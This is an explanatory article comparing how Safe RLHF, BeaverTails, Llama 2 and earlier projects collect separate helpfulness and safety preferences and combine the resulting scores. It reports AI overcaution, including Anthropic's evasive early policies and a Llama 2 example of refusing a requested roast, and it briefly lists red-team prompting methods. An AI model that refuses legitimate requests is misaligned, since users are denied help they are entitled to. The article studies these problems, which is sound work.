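# Separate Helpfulness and Safety Questions in Preference Annotation: Safe RLHF, BeaverTails and Llama 2

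## How annotators' answers train a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer hires annotators, shows them two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the chat model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

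A "better" answer may be more helpful, meaning that it does more of what the user asked, or safer, meaning that it contains less harmful content and gives less assistance with harm. (Many papers call safety "harmlessness.") The two qualities conflict on a minority of prompts, and there the annotators' choice depends heavily on exactly what the developer asked them. The developer can ask which answer is better overall, or can ask separate questions about helpfulness and safety and train a separate scoring model on each set of replies. Peking University's BeaverTails and Safe RLHF projects and Meta's Llama 2 chat models all took the second approach in 2023. These projects changed several parts of the training process at once, so it is hard to tell how much the separate questions contributed to the results.

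### From ranked answers to a trained model

The pipeline that later papers treat as conventional comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue internet text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

The contractors first wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the team sampled several answers from its models for each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 such pairs, so ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model altered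 to return a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the last stage, the language model being trained, usually called the policy, generated answers to about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators took no part in this stage, and the scores were the policy's only feedback.

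This makes errors in the reward model harmful, because training pushes the policy towards answers that score well, even when they don't deserve to. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the effect at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one model while checking its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the model used in training giving higher scores. To limit the damage, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

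A preference pair records only which answer won, whereas the policy needs a number. The standard bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, for which the formula gives about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would pick A. A difference of 2 would raise the figure to 88, and equal scores would give 50. The developer trains the model to minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the annotator's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, in which case training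 moves the two scores closer together.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score of zero means nothing until someone defines it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. A reward model of this kind therefore ranks answers without measuring whether any of them is acceptable. If both answers in a pair explain how to build a bomb, the annotator still has to choose one, and training still raises its score.

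The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. In a cross-validation test, reward models were 72 per cent accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they had been trained on, and 70 per cent accurate for other contractors.

### One pair, two rankings

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Answer B complies with a complete, well-structured reply. B ranks first on helpfulness because it does what the user asked, but A ranks first on safety. An annotator who judged each answer on its own would label A safe and B unsafe.

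Annotators who are asked only the overall question must each resolve this conflict on their own. For a prompt about serial killing, nearly all of them would presumably choose A. Milder prompts divide them. If a user asks how lock-picking works, one annotator may prefer a full explanation and another a guarded one. If 60 in 100 prefer the guarded answer, the reward model will fit a score difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It would fit the same difference to two soup recipes if 60 in 100 annotators preferred the slightly clearer one. All 100 annotators may have agreed on which lock-picking answer was more helpful and which was safer, and differed only over how much weight to give caution, but the score difference doesn't record this.

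Developers rarely have 100 opinions on a pair of responses. Because of cost, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so each of those labels reflected how one person weighed helpfulness against safety.

Dai and colleagues argue that separate questions free annotators from the tension between helpfulness and safety. This is plausible, but someone still has to weigh the two. When the helpfulness label favours response B and the safety label favours response A, the policy must still learn to write one or the other, and the developer who combines the scores makes that decision instead of the annotator. There is a case for leaving it with the annotator, who can see the actual prompt and can be strict about one request and relaxed about the next. A developer who uses an overall question and worries about inconsistency can explain the tradeoff in the instructions,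 so that each annotator doesn't have to improvise. The advantage of separate labels is that they record the disagreement in the data, so the developer can see it and change the balance later without paying for new annotation.

### Where helpfulness and safety can stay apart

A developer can separate helpfulness from safety at three places in this pipeline: the question annotators answer, the scoring model trained on their answers, and the rule that combines the scores into a training signal. Each is a separate choice, though papers and commentators often credit "decoupling" as if it were a single technique.

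Separating the question means that annotators judge helpfulness separately from safety. They may judge both on the same pair of answers, in which case the two labels can differ, or judge each on different pairs from different conversations.

A developer who asks annotators separate questions about helpfulness and safety can train a separate reward model on each set of labels or a single reward model on all of them. With a single model, the balance between the two aims depends on how much of each kind of data is used in training.

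A combination rule is needed only when there are two scores, because the reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number per answer. The simplest rule subtracts a fixed multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score. In an invented example for the serial-killer prompt, the refusal, A, scores −1 for helpfulness and −2 for harm, while the compliant answer, B, scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for harm. With a weight of 0.5 on harm, A comes to 0 and B to 0.5, so training favours the murder advice. With a weight of 1, A comes to 1 and B to −1, so training favours the refusal. The switch happens at a weight of 0.6. The policy can therefore learn opposite behaviour from the same annotators' answers and scoring models, depending on the weight.

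Safe RLHF asks annotators separate questions about helpfulness and safety, trains a scoring model for each, and adjusts the weight on harm during training. If its policy turns out both safer and more helpful than a conventionally trained one, the cause could be the annotators' clearer judgements, the second scoring model, the changing weight or some combination. Separating these effects requires experiments that vary one factor while holding the other two fixed. Three projects from 2022 made different choices about the questions, models and weighting, and their difficulties explain much of what the Peking University group was trying to fix.

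### InstructGPT and the order of priorities

OpenAI trained one reward model on contractors' preference rankings, so a single score covered both helpfulness and safety. The team still had to tell contractors which consideration came first. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

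The evaluation guidelines also told contractors, as an exception, to rate the more helpful answer higher if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as therapy, a loan application or medical advice. This exception applies the written tradeoff described above to an overall question.

So the question "which is better?" meant one thing in training and another in testing, and the reward model learned only the first meaning. Consistent with this, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT usually followed the user's instruction even when that could lead to real harm, and that it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when users told it to be as biased as possible. They left refusals to later work, but warned that a model that learned to refuse might over-generalise and turn down innocuous requests.

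For a time, contractors also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. For evaluation, the team instead used narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

### Anthropic's two tasks and one reward model

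Anthropic asked about helpfulness and harmfulness separately but did not take the separation further. Bai and colleagues ran two collection tasks with slightly different interfaces. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and, at each turn of the conversation, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they wrote red-team prompts, meant to draw out an unsafe answer, and chose the more harmful of two answers. The team mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues later criticised this vagueness in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). The tasks produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons.

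Each pair in Anthropic's data belonged to only one task, so no pair has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label. If a crowdworker had red-teamed the model with the serial-killer question, the dataset would record that the compliant answer was more harmful, but not that it was also more helpful. Because Anthropic collected the two kinds of label on separate conversations, its data cannot be used to measure how often the two criteria conflict on a single pair.

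The team then trained one reward model on the mixture. For comparison, they trained a model only on helpfulness data, and it scored far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on the harmlessness comparisons. A model trained only on harmlessness data did similarly badly on the helpfulness comparisons. These models had learned something close to the opposite preference, presumably because the compliant answer to a red-team prompt is so often the harmful one. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, especially in large models. When the team raised the weight on the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

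Bai and colleagues' suggested explanation is that the mixed model may in effect first sort a conversation into one of the two kinds and then score it by the matching standard. If they are right, a reward model could sort borderline prompts, which are harmless but look dangerous, often because of a single word, with the red-team data. It would then give refusals a high score, and the policy would learn false refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because of a mistaken safety concern.

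Early in the project, many policies were over-cautious. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-team prompt, and a policy can learn to do this far more easily than it can learn to be useful.

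Asking red-team crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer made this problem worse. Each conversation continued from the answer they picked, so beyond the opening turn the data held almost no examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The team wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps try to talk the user out of the plan, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". They asked for the more harmful answer because they wanted to find out how far a determined user could push the model, and because crowdworkers in early trials got confused and made errors when they had to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful answer. To compensate, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they describe as a partial fix. Their final model still declined to name the most beautiful person, saying that an AI assistant has no opinion on such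 things.

Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) more bluntly attributed the same assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different fixes. A developer can correct an imbalance in the data by adding more of one kind, but if the annotators themselves prefer a bare refusal, more of their labels will not help, and the developer has to change the instructions. For their new evaluations, the Anthropic team told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two answers were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason their helpfulness-only models and their helpful-and-harmless models did not differ more in measured harmlessness. The measured size of a safety improvement therefore depends partly on how evaluators are asked to judge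 refusals.

### Sparrow's individual rules

DeepMind separated all three in Sparrow, a dialogue agent that searches the web to help it answer factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules, including rules against threatening statements and financial advice. In the rule task, a participant saw a single rule, tried to talk the agent into breaking it and then judged whether it had. In the preference task, raters picked the best of several possible replies. DeepMind used the preferences to train one kind of reward model and the rule judgements to train another, which estimates the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule.

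The team combined preference and rule scores in two ways. To choose among several finished replies, Sparrow multiplied a rescaled preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply followed each rule. During reinforcement learning, the team put the preference score and the average rule score on a common scale and added them. Under both formulas, a high enough preference score can outweigh a broken rule. If all 23 rules count equally and a reply is certain to follow 22 of them, reducing its chance of following the last one from 100 to 1 per cent lowers the geometric mean by about 18 per cent and the plain average by about 4 per cent.

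Training on preferences alone made Sparrow's replies much more popular with raters, but it also made Sparrow break more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and raters still clearly preferred the agent to the untrained baseline. Participants who tried to make the final system break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. This is decent evidence that a second score helps when the first leaves out safety, though the team did not test a single reward model trained on both kinds of judgement.

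Glaese and colleagues also compared narrow safety questions with a broad one, using 1,078 dialogues, each judged independently by two raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a dialogue had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken a general rule against harmful statements. A classifier that took the specific rule as an input also detected violations better than a general safety classifier trained on the same dialogues. However, at least 19 of 566 dialogues that probed the general rule turned up harms that no specific rule covered. Because the comparison includes only safety questions, it supports asking about safety precisely but doesn't show whether annotators do better when they judge helpfulness and safety separately.

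Sparrow's separation of helpfulness from safety was also incomplete. In the preference task, raters chose the best reply overall, but the team used their choices as a proxy for helpfulness. Many of these raters had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. The researchers give this as one possible reason why training did not reduce violations of several rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Safe RLHF avoided this overall judgment by having annotators rank the same two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety, with instructions to treat each criterion independently.

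## What the annotators were told

Safe RLHF took its annotation scheme from BeaverTails, a dataset the same Peking University group had released a few months earlier. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes the two guides its annotators used. One explains how to decide whether an answer is safe, and the other explains how to rank several answers to the same prompt, once for safety and once for helpfulness. Both guides are blunt and settle most questions by example, and in places they differ from the tidier definitions in the body of the paper.

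The group took its prompts from existing collections of red-team questions, keeping only the first question of each conversation. Alpaca-7B, a small open model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, generated the answers, usually three per prompt. The answers averaged about 61 words.

Ji and colleagues published the data in two sizes. The smaller release has 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, each judged by a single annotator. The larger has 333,963 safety judgements on 99,734 distinct pairs, with an average of 3.34 annotators per pair. About 55 per cent of these judgements are "unsafe". The larger release also has 361,903 comparisons between two answers, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety.

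### Fourteen ways to be unsafe

In the first stage, an annotator reads a prompt and one answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, incitement, and aiding and abetting
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
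- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

The answer earns a "safe" label only if it clears all 14.

The label applies to the question and answer together. A dangerous question doesn't make the pair unsafe, because, according to the guide, "a targeted A can remove the risk of Q". An answer that looks harmless by itself can also be part of an unsafe pair. In one of the guide's examples, a user claims that Jews control the global financial system, and the reply is "I agree!" The reply contains no slur or instructions, but the guide marks the pair unsafe because the reply doesn't rebut the claim.

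The guide sets sensible limits on some categories. It doesn't count pest control as animal abuse, or telling a user how many children Bill Gates has as a privacy violation. Other categories are surprisingly broad, and violence includes encouraging users to take part in demonstrations. The guide also treats a strong opinion on a contested political subject as unsafe, and warns that even accurate statistics about a disadvantaged group call for a cautious answer. The assistant must withhold someone's personal details even from a user who says they are a relative, since it can't know who the user's family are.

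False statements count as unsafe only when they concern personal safety, law or morality. The guide's example of a harmless falsehood is an answer that describes 6 January 2021 as the date of a Ukrainian presidential election. Its example of a harmful one is about drink-driving: "It's illegal, but please drive slowly when you do".

### Two rankings of the same answers

In the second stage, the annotator sees one prompt with several answers, each carrying its label from the first stage, and ranks them twice.

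For the helpfulness ranking, the guide tells annotators to set safety aside and judge only whether the answer gives the questioner what they wanted. It says that law and morality don't matter and that "what is important is to get the job done!" If someone asks for a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan counts as more helpful. When two answers are similar, annotators should prefer the more persuasive, specific, credible and influential one.

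For the safety ranking, the best answer is the one that most fully removes the risk in the question without adding any of its own. Between two similarly safe answers, annotators should prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance and less legal risk. An assistant can stay safe by refusing, which the guide compares to being a "non-stick pan" to which no question sticks, but an answer ranks higher if it offers advice, facts, a legal basis or moral guidance. Whatever the annotator's own judgement, every answer labelled safe must rank above every answer labelled unsafe, and the guide calls any other order a logical error.

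Suppose a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, one of the prompts Ji and colleagues use to demonstrate their trained model. One answer gives a workable plan for shoplifting, a second says only "I can't help with that", and a third says that theft is a crime and suggests a food bank. In the first stage, annotators label the plan unsafe under the category for theft and the other two answers safe. The helpfulness ranking puts the plan first and probably the food-bank answer second, since it offers some help to a hungry user. The safety ranking puts the food-bank answer first, the bare refusal second and the plan last. The two rankings therefore conflict when the plan is compared with either refusal, but they agree that the food-bank answer is better than the bare refusal.

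That agreement shows that the two questions overlap. Most people would call advice and facts helpful, and the safety guide awards points for them. Annotators were supposed to treat the criteria independently, but the safety ranking already includes a judgement about which safe answers are useful. This is probably good for the resulting model, though it means the safety scores measure more than the absence of harm.

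Accuracy, by contrast, is not a firm criterion in either ranking. The guide says in bold that "we do not consider Honesty!", apart from matters of law, morality and personal safety, and it tells annotators to leave correctness out of the helpfulness ranking. The answer about the Ukrainian election would pass as safe, and it could also rank well on helpfulness if it were fluent and to the point. The body of the paper, however, suggests that accuracy does count towards helpfulness, since it describes a detailed recipe for methamphetamine as helpful because of its "accuracy and thoroughness".

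Because safe answers must rank first, an answer that one first-stage annotator wrongly marks unsafe falls below every safe alternative, however unhelpful those are. Second-stage annotators who thought a label was wrong could flag it and rank the answers using their own view of that answer's safety. The researchers then reviewed the comparison. Ji and colleagues say this happened rarely.

Dai and colleagues say they wrote the guides partly because, in early consultations, crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions". Separate questions may spare annotators from weighing helpfulness against safety, but annotators must then ignore something that would ordinarily decide their answer. This can feel odd, as when they have to credit a burglary plan for being thorough.

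Safe RLHF applied the scheme in three rounds, each time to answers from the latest version of the model. Every prompt had three to six answers, which yield three to 15 pairs. Some prompts had no connection to safety, and from the second round on, the researchers added attack prompts of their own that had succeeded against the current model. Annotators could discard invalid pairs.

The group later expanded the scheme in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, 19 harm categories instead of 14, and a severity level for each harm. Its 166,800 comparisons include both the two separate rankings and a single overall preference, for which annotators used condensed guidelines covering all the criteria together. This makes the dataset unusually useful for comparing separate rankings with a single preference. But according to the project's release notes, as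 reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, people and AI annotated the data jointly.

### The failed first fortnight

The two-stage process was the group's second attempt. For the first two weeks, annotators judged whether each answer was safe and then ranked the answers for helpfulness and for safety, all in one pass. The researchers rejected every batch. AIJet Data, the company that employed the annotators, urgently asked for face-to-face meetings.

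Most of the trouble came from the safety judgement. Researchers and annotators disagreed about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, particularly whether a wrong answer is harmful because it is wrong, and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. Since the rankings depended on the safety labels, many of the rankings were unusable too. Ji and colleagues concluded that their criteria had been too simple. They moved the safety judgement into a separate stage and broke it into the 14 categories, so that annotators answered a series of yes-or-no questions.

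Agreement between annotators and researchers in quality checks then rose by about 15 per cent. The failed version had already asked for separate helpfulness and safety rankings, and only the safety task changed, so the rise should not be credited to separating the two. The result fits DeepMind's experience with Sparrow, where raters agreed more often about specific rules than about harm in general.

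Even that reading needs some caution, because no comparison team kept using the old process. Agreement rose over two months from between 60 and 70 per cent to between 88 and 92 per cent, but the annotators also gained practice in that time, and the researchers answered their questions almost daily. Ji and colleagues call the new process a significant factor in the improvement, which seems fair, but their figures can't separate its effect from that of the training that accompanied it.

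### Llama 2's two collections

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta had annotators write the prompts themselves. They then read two answers from different variants of the model, chose one, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Conversations could run for several turns and averaged 3.9, whereas the Peking University data consist of single questions and answers.

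Meta collected helpfulness and safety preferences separately. For helpfulness, annotators judged how well an answer fulfilled the request and supplied the information it asked for. For safety, they wrote prompts they thought would provoke unsafe behaviour and picked the safest answer. Touvron and colleagues say separating the two let them give annotators more specific guidance on each.

The safety team's instructions for writing prompts covered both subject and method of attack. The subjects were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and "unqualified advice", which covers medicine, finance and law. The methods included false premises, deliberate misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English.

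Meta also said that a good answer to such a prompt should first deal with any immediate danger, then address the prompt by explaining the risks to the user, and finally add further information if possible. For the grocery thief, that would presumably mean explaining the legal consequences and then offering something useful, much like the answer ranked safest in the Peking University guide.

Under the guidelines, annotators also had to avoid categories of "negative user experience". The published summary of these categories lists only harmful content: promoting or enabling crime, promoting or enabling dangerous behaviour, offensive or abusive behaviour, and sexually explicit material. It does not include needless refusals or moral lectures, though users might well call those negative experiences too.

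Meta explicitly told annotators to put harmlessness ahead of being informative or helpful whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer in any way. This instruction applied to answers the annotators wrote themselves, which Meta used to train the model before collecting preferences. It reverses the order that OpenAI gave its contractors when they labelled InstructGPT's training data. In one example that Touvron and colleagues print, an annotator wrote a prompt asking for a brutal, sweary roast, then a reply that declines and recommends constructive feedback instead. The reply was an example for the model to copy, though many people would regard it as a false refusal, since the user is asking to be insulted.

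In the safety collection, annotators chose between two answers and labelled each as safe or unsafe. Meta excluded every pair in which an annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, on the ground that "safer responses will also be better/preferred by humans". Because annotators were asked which answer was safest, such a choice was presumably a mistake, and the exclusion serves the same purpose as the Peking University rule against logical errors. Of the remaining pairs, 18 per cent had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, 47 per cent had two safe answers and 35 per cent had two unsafe ones. These figures don't show how many pairs were excluded.

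In 82 per cent of the safety pairs, annotators could not choose between the answers by the safe-or-unsafe label alone. When both answers were unsafe, they had to pick the less harmful one. When both were safe, they had to rely on the description of a good safe answer, or on their own sense of what "safest" means when neither answer is dangerous. If they took it to mean "most cautious", nearly half the safety data would reward caution that made answers no safer.

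Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons across the two collections, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became quicker. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. As the model improved, annotators increasingly rated the difference between two answers as negligible. The safety collection seems to have been much smaller, since Meta had roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples and 100,000 safety samples when it later tested the effect of adding safety data.

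Meta again asked an overall question when it compared the finished model with its competitors for helpfulness. Evaluators saw two answers and rated on a seven-point scale which was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". As with InstructGPT, the evaluators answered a different question from the annotators whose preferences were used to train the model.

### The two protocols compared

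| | Peking University | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Existing red-team collections; Safe RLHF adds ordinary prompts and its researchers' attacks | Annotators write their own |
| Length | One question and one answer | 3.9 turns on average |
| Answers to each prompt | Usually three or more | Two |
| Questions about those answers | Helpfulness and safety | Helpfulness or safety |
| Helpfulness instruction | Ignore law, morality and correctness; reward getting the job done | Reward fulfilling the request and supplying the information |
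| Safety instruction | Reward removing the risk; guidance beats a bare refusal | Pick the safest answer; good answers address danger, explain risks, then inform |
| Safe-or-unsafe label | On every answer, after checking 14 categories | In the safety collection only |
| Unsafe answer placed above a safe one for safety | The guide forbids it | Meta drops the pair |
| Extra rating | Confidence, from 0 to 3 | Strength of preference, in four steps |
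| Comparisons | 361,903 in the larger BeaverTails release, each with both labels | 1,418,091 across the two collections |

The most important difference is in the fourth row. Peking University asked annotators both questions about the same answers, so its data show how often the more helpful answer is also the less safe one. Meta used different prompts for the two questions, so its data, like Anthropic's, cannot show this.

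One practical advantage of Meta's arrangement is that annotators apply one standard at a time and never have to rate a crime plan as helpful. Another is that they write the prompts themselves, so they can target the current model's weaknesses, whereas BeaverTails relied on questions people had written to expose failures in earlier systems.

### Who the annotators were

Peking University worked through AIJet, which assembled about 200 candidates. Each had passed the College English Test, a Chinese national examination. The 70 who got the job had also matched the researchers' answers on at least 90 per cent of a screening test. They worked full time, eight hours a day on weekdays, for an estimated 7.02 to 9.09 US dollars an hour, against a minimum wage in Beijing of 3.55 dollars. (Dai and colleagues describe the same pay as 1.98 to 2.56 times the local hourly average, but those are the ratios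 to the minimum wage.)

AIJet's reviewers checked each annotated pair. The researchers then sampled at least 10 per cent of every batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the labels. Rejecting a batch required two researchers. The researchers did not require complete agreement because they thought it would be unrealistic, too expensive for AIJet and likely to introduce more of their own biases.

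The researchers wrote the guide, set the entrance test and marked the work, so an annotator who passed had learned to judge roughly as they did. Some of this influence was unavoidable. Annotators agreed with one another only a little over 60 per cent of the time on each ranking in the larger release. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their team had similar cultural backgrounds and may represent a narrow range of preferences. This matters more for some categories than others. People in most countries would label a shoplifting plan unsafe, but a team elsewhere might not have classified encouragement to join a demonstration as violence.

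Meta hired annotators through outside vendors and gave candidates four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of them. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they matched the Meta team's preferences on more than 26. In the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff marked the answers by hand.

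Experienced content managers then reviewed the annotations. They approved work that followed the prompt's instructions, fitted the conversation, had no language errors and avoided the four harmful categories. They fixed small faults themselves and sent back anything that needed major changes. These criteria suit written answers better than choices between two answers, for which grammar is irrelevant. Both groups selected annotators for agreement with the developer, but Peking University explains much more clearly how it checked the preference labels afterwards.

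### What the wording would teach about refusal

Neither group varied its instructions to see how refusals changed, so the instructions' effect can only be inferred. The differences are easiest to see with a borderline prompt, such as a user asking how to steal the show at a talent contest.

Under Meta's protocol, this prompt would most likely appear, if at all, in the helpfulness collection, where a refusal would lose to an answer. But the safety scorer learns mainly from the safety collection, where words like "steal" appear in prompts written to cause trouble. It could therefore come to favour refusals on borderline prompts, as Anthropic's reward model might have done. The category of unqualified advice might lead it to favour refusals on ordinary requests too. Meta's safety test prompts in this category include questions about how to find out whether one has cancer and how to handle credit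 card debt when one wants a new car. The guidance on good safe answers should at least discourage curt refusals, so the model would probably explain the risks and offer an alternative when it declines, as it does in the reply about the roast.

Peking University's guide does less to encourage false refusals. Tips for the talent contest and a refusal would both count as safe in all 14 harm categories. Annotators would easily prefer the tips on helpfulness, and probably on safety too, because the guide favors answers with advice and facts over evasive ones. But BeaverTails drew on red-team questions, so it has few plainly innocent prompts from which a model could learn not to refuse harmless requests, although Safe RLHF added some. Some of the categories are also so broad that an annotator who follows the guide literally might label an answer unsafe for encouraging a user to join a peaceful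 march. The ordering rule would then rank that answer below a flat refusal.

A reward model that accurately learned the helpfulness ranking would reward the chat model for answering truly harmful prompts with the best crime plan it could produce. Only the safety scores can counteract this, and only if they are weighted heavily enough.

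## How two sets of labels become one training signal

Safe RLHF and Llama 2 each have a helpfulness scorer and a safety scorer, but they combine the scores differently. Safe RLHF subtracts a multiple of the safety score from the helpfulness score and adjusts that multiple during training. Llama 2 uses only one of the two scores for each answer, chosen mainly based on the prompt.

### Safe RLHF's reward and cost losses

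Dai and colleagues built both scoring models from LLaMA-7B, the model underneath Alpaca-7B, by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. If annotators ranked answer $y_w$ above answer $y_l$, the loss on that pair is the standard one:

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big)$$

Here R is the reward model's score, which also depends on the prompt, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

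The cost model learns from the safety rankings of the same pairs, but in reverse. The "winner" is the more harmful answer, so a high cost means more harm. In the serial-killer pair, the compliant answer therefore wins both comparisons, once for being more helpful and once for being more harmful. The cost loss also uses the safe-or-unsafe labels from the first annotation stage. Let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Then:

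$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

The first term depends only on the ranking. The other two are larger when an unsafe answer has a negative cost or a safe answer has a positive one.

Suppose the compliant answer has a cost of 2 and the refusal has a cost of −3. The ranking term is about 0.01 and the other two terms are 0.13 and 0.05, for a total of 0.18. Now add 4 to both costs, which raises them to 6 and 1. The ranking term stays the same because the difference is still 5, but the safe refusal now has a positive cost, so its term rises from 0.05 to 1.31 and training would push that cost back below zero.

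In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of each score to both losses, to stabilise training and help the models generalise.

### What a cost of zero means

An ordinary ranking model can't provide this boundary, because its loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. A bomb recipe could therefore get a lower harm score than a refusal to a different question.

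Dai and colleagues checked this by training an ordinary ranking model on their first-round safety rankings. It correctly predicted 69.5 per cent of the test-set rankings but only 55.4 per cent of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. The first-round cost model got 74.5 per cent of rankings and 95.6 per cent of labels right. Since the ranking model never saw a safety label, the comparison is good evidence that a safety threshold requires absolute labels, though it doesn't show that this loss is the best way to use them.

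The added terms still fit the Bradley–Terry model. Imagine that every prompt has an answer, $y_0$, lying exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of zero. The probability that some other answer y is more harmful than $y_0$ is then:

$$P(y \succ y_0) = \sigma\big(C(y) - C(y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(y)\big)$$

An "unsafe" label amounts to a judgement that y is more harmful than the imagined answer, and a "safe" label to the opposite. The compliant answer's cost of 2 gives an 88 per cent probability that it is more harmful than the imagined answer. The refusal's cost of −3 gives a 95 per cent probability that it is less harmful. Nobody has to write the imagined answer, because the formula needs only its cost. That cost is zero for every prompt, so costs can be compared across prompts.

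### From a safety limit to a weight

With a meaningful zero, a developer can state safety as a limit. Dai and colleagues would ideally maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

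$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and the averages are over training prompts and the policy's answers to them. The constraint holds only when the average cost is at or below −d, so a larger d makes it stricter. The limit −d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to "overshoot" the constraint.

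They then used the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for turning a constrained problem into one with an adjustable penalty:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the weight on cost. Training alternates between updating the policy to lower the bracketed quantity, which means raising reward and reducing cost, and updating λ to raise that quantity. If the policy breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive, so λ rises and penalizes the violation more heavily. If the policy is within the limit, $J_C$ is negative, so λ falls and training puts relatively more weight on helpfulness.

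For a single answer, this amounts to a score of R − λC. (The constant d is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher.) Take a harmful answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal with a reward of −1 and a cost of −3:

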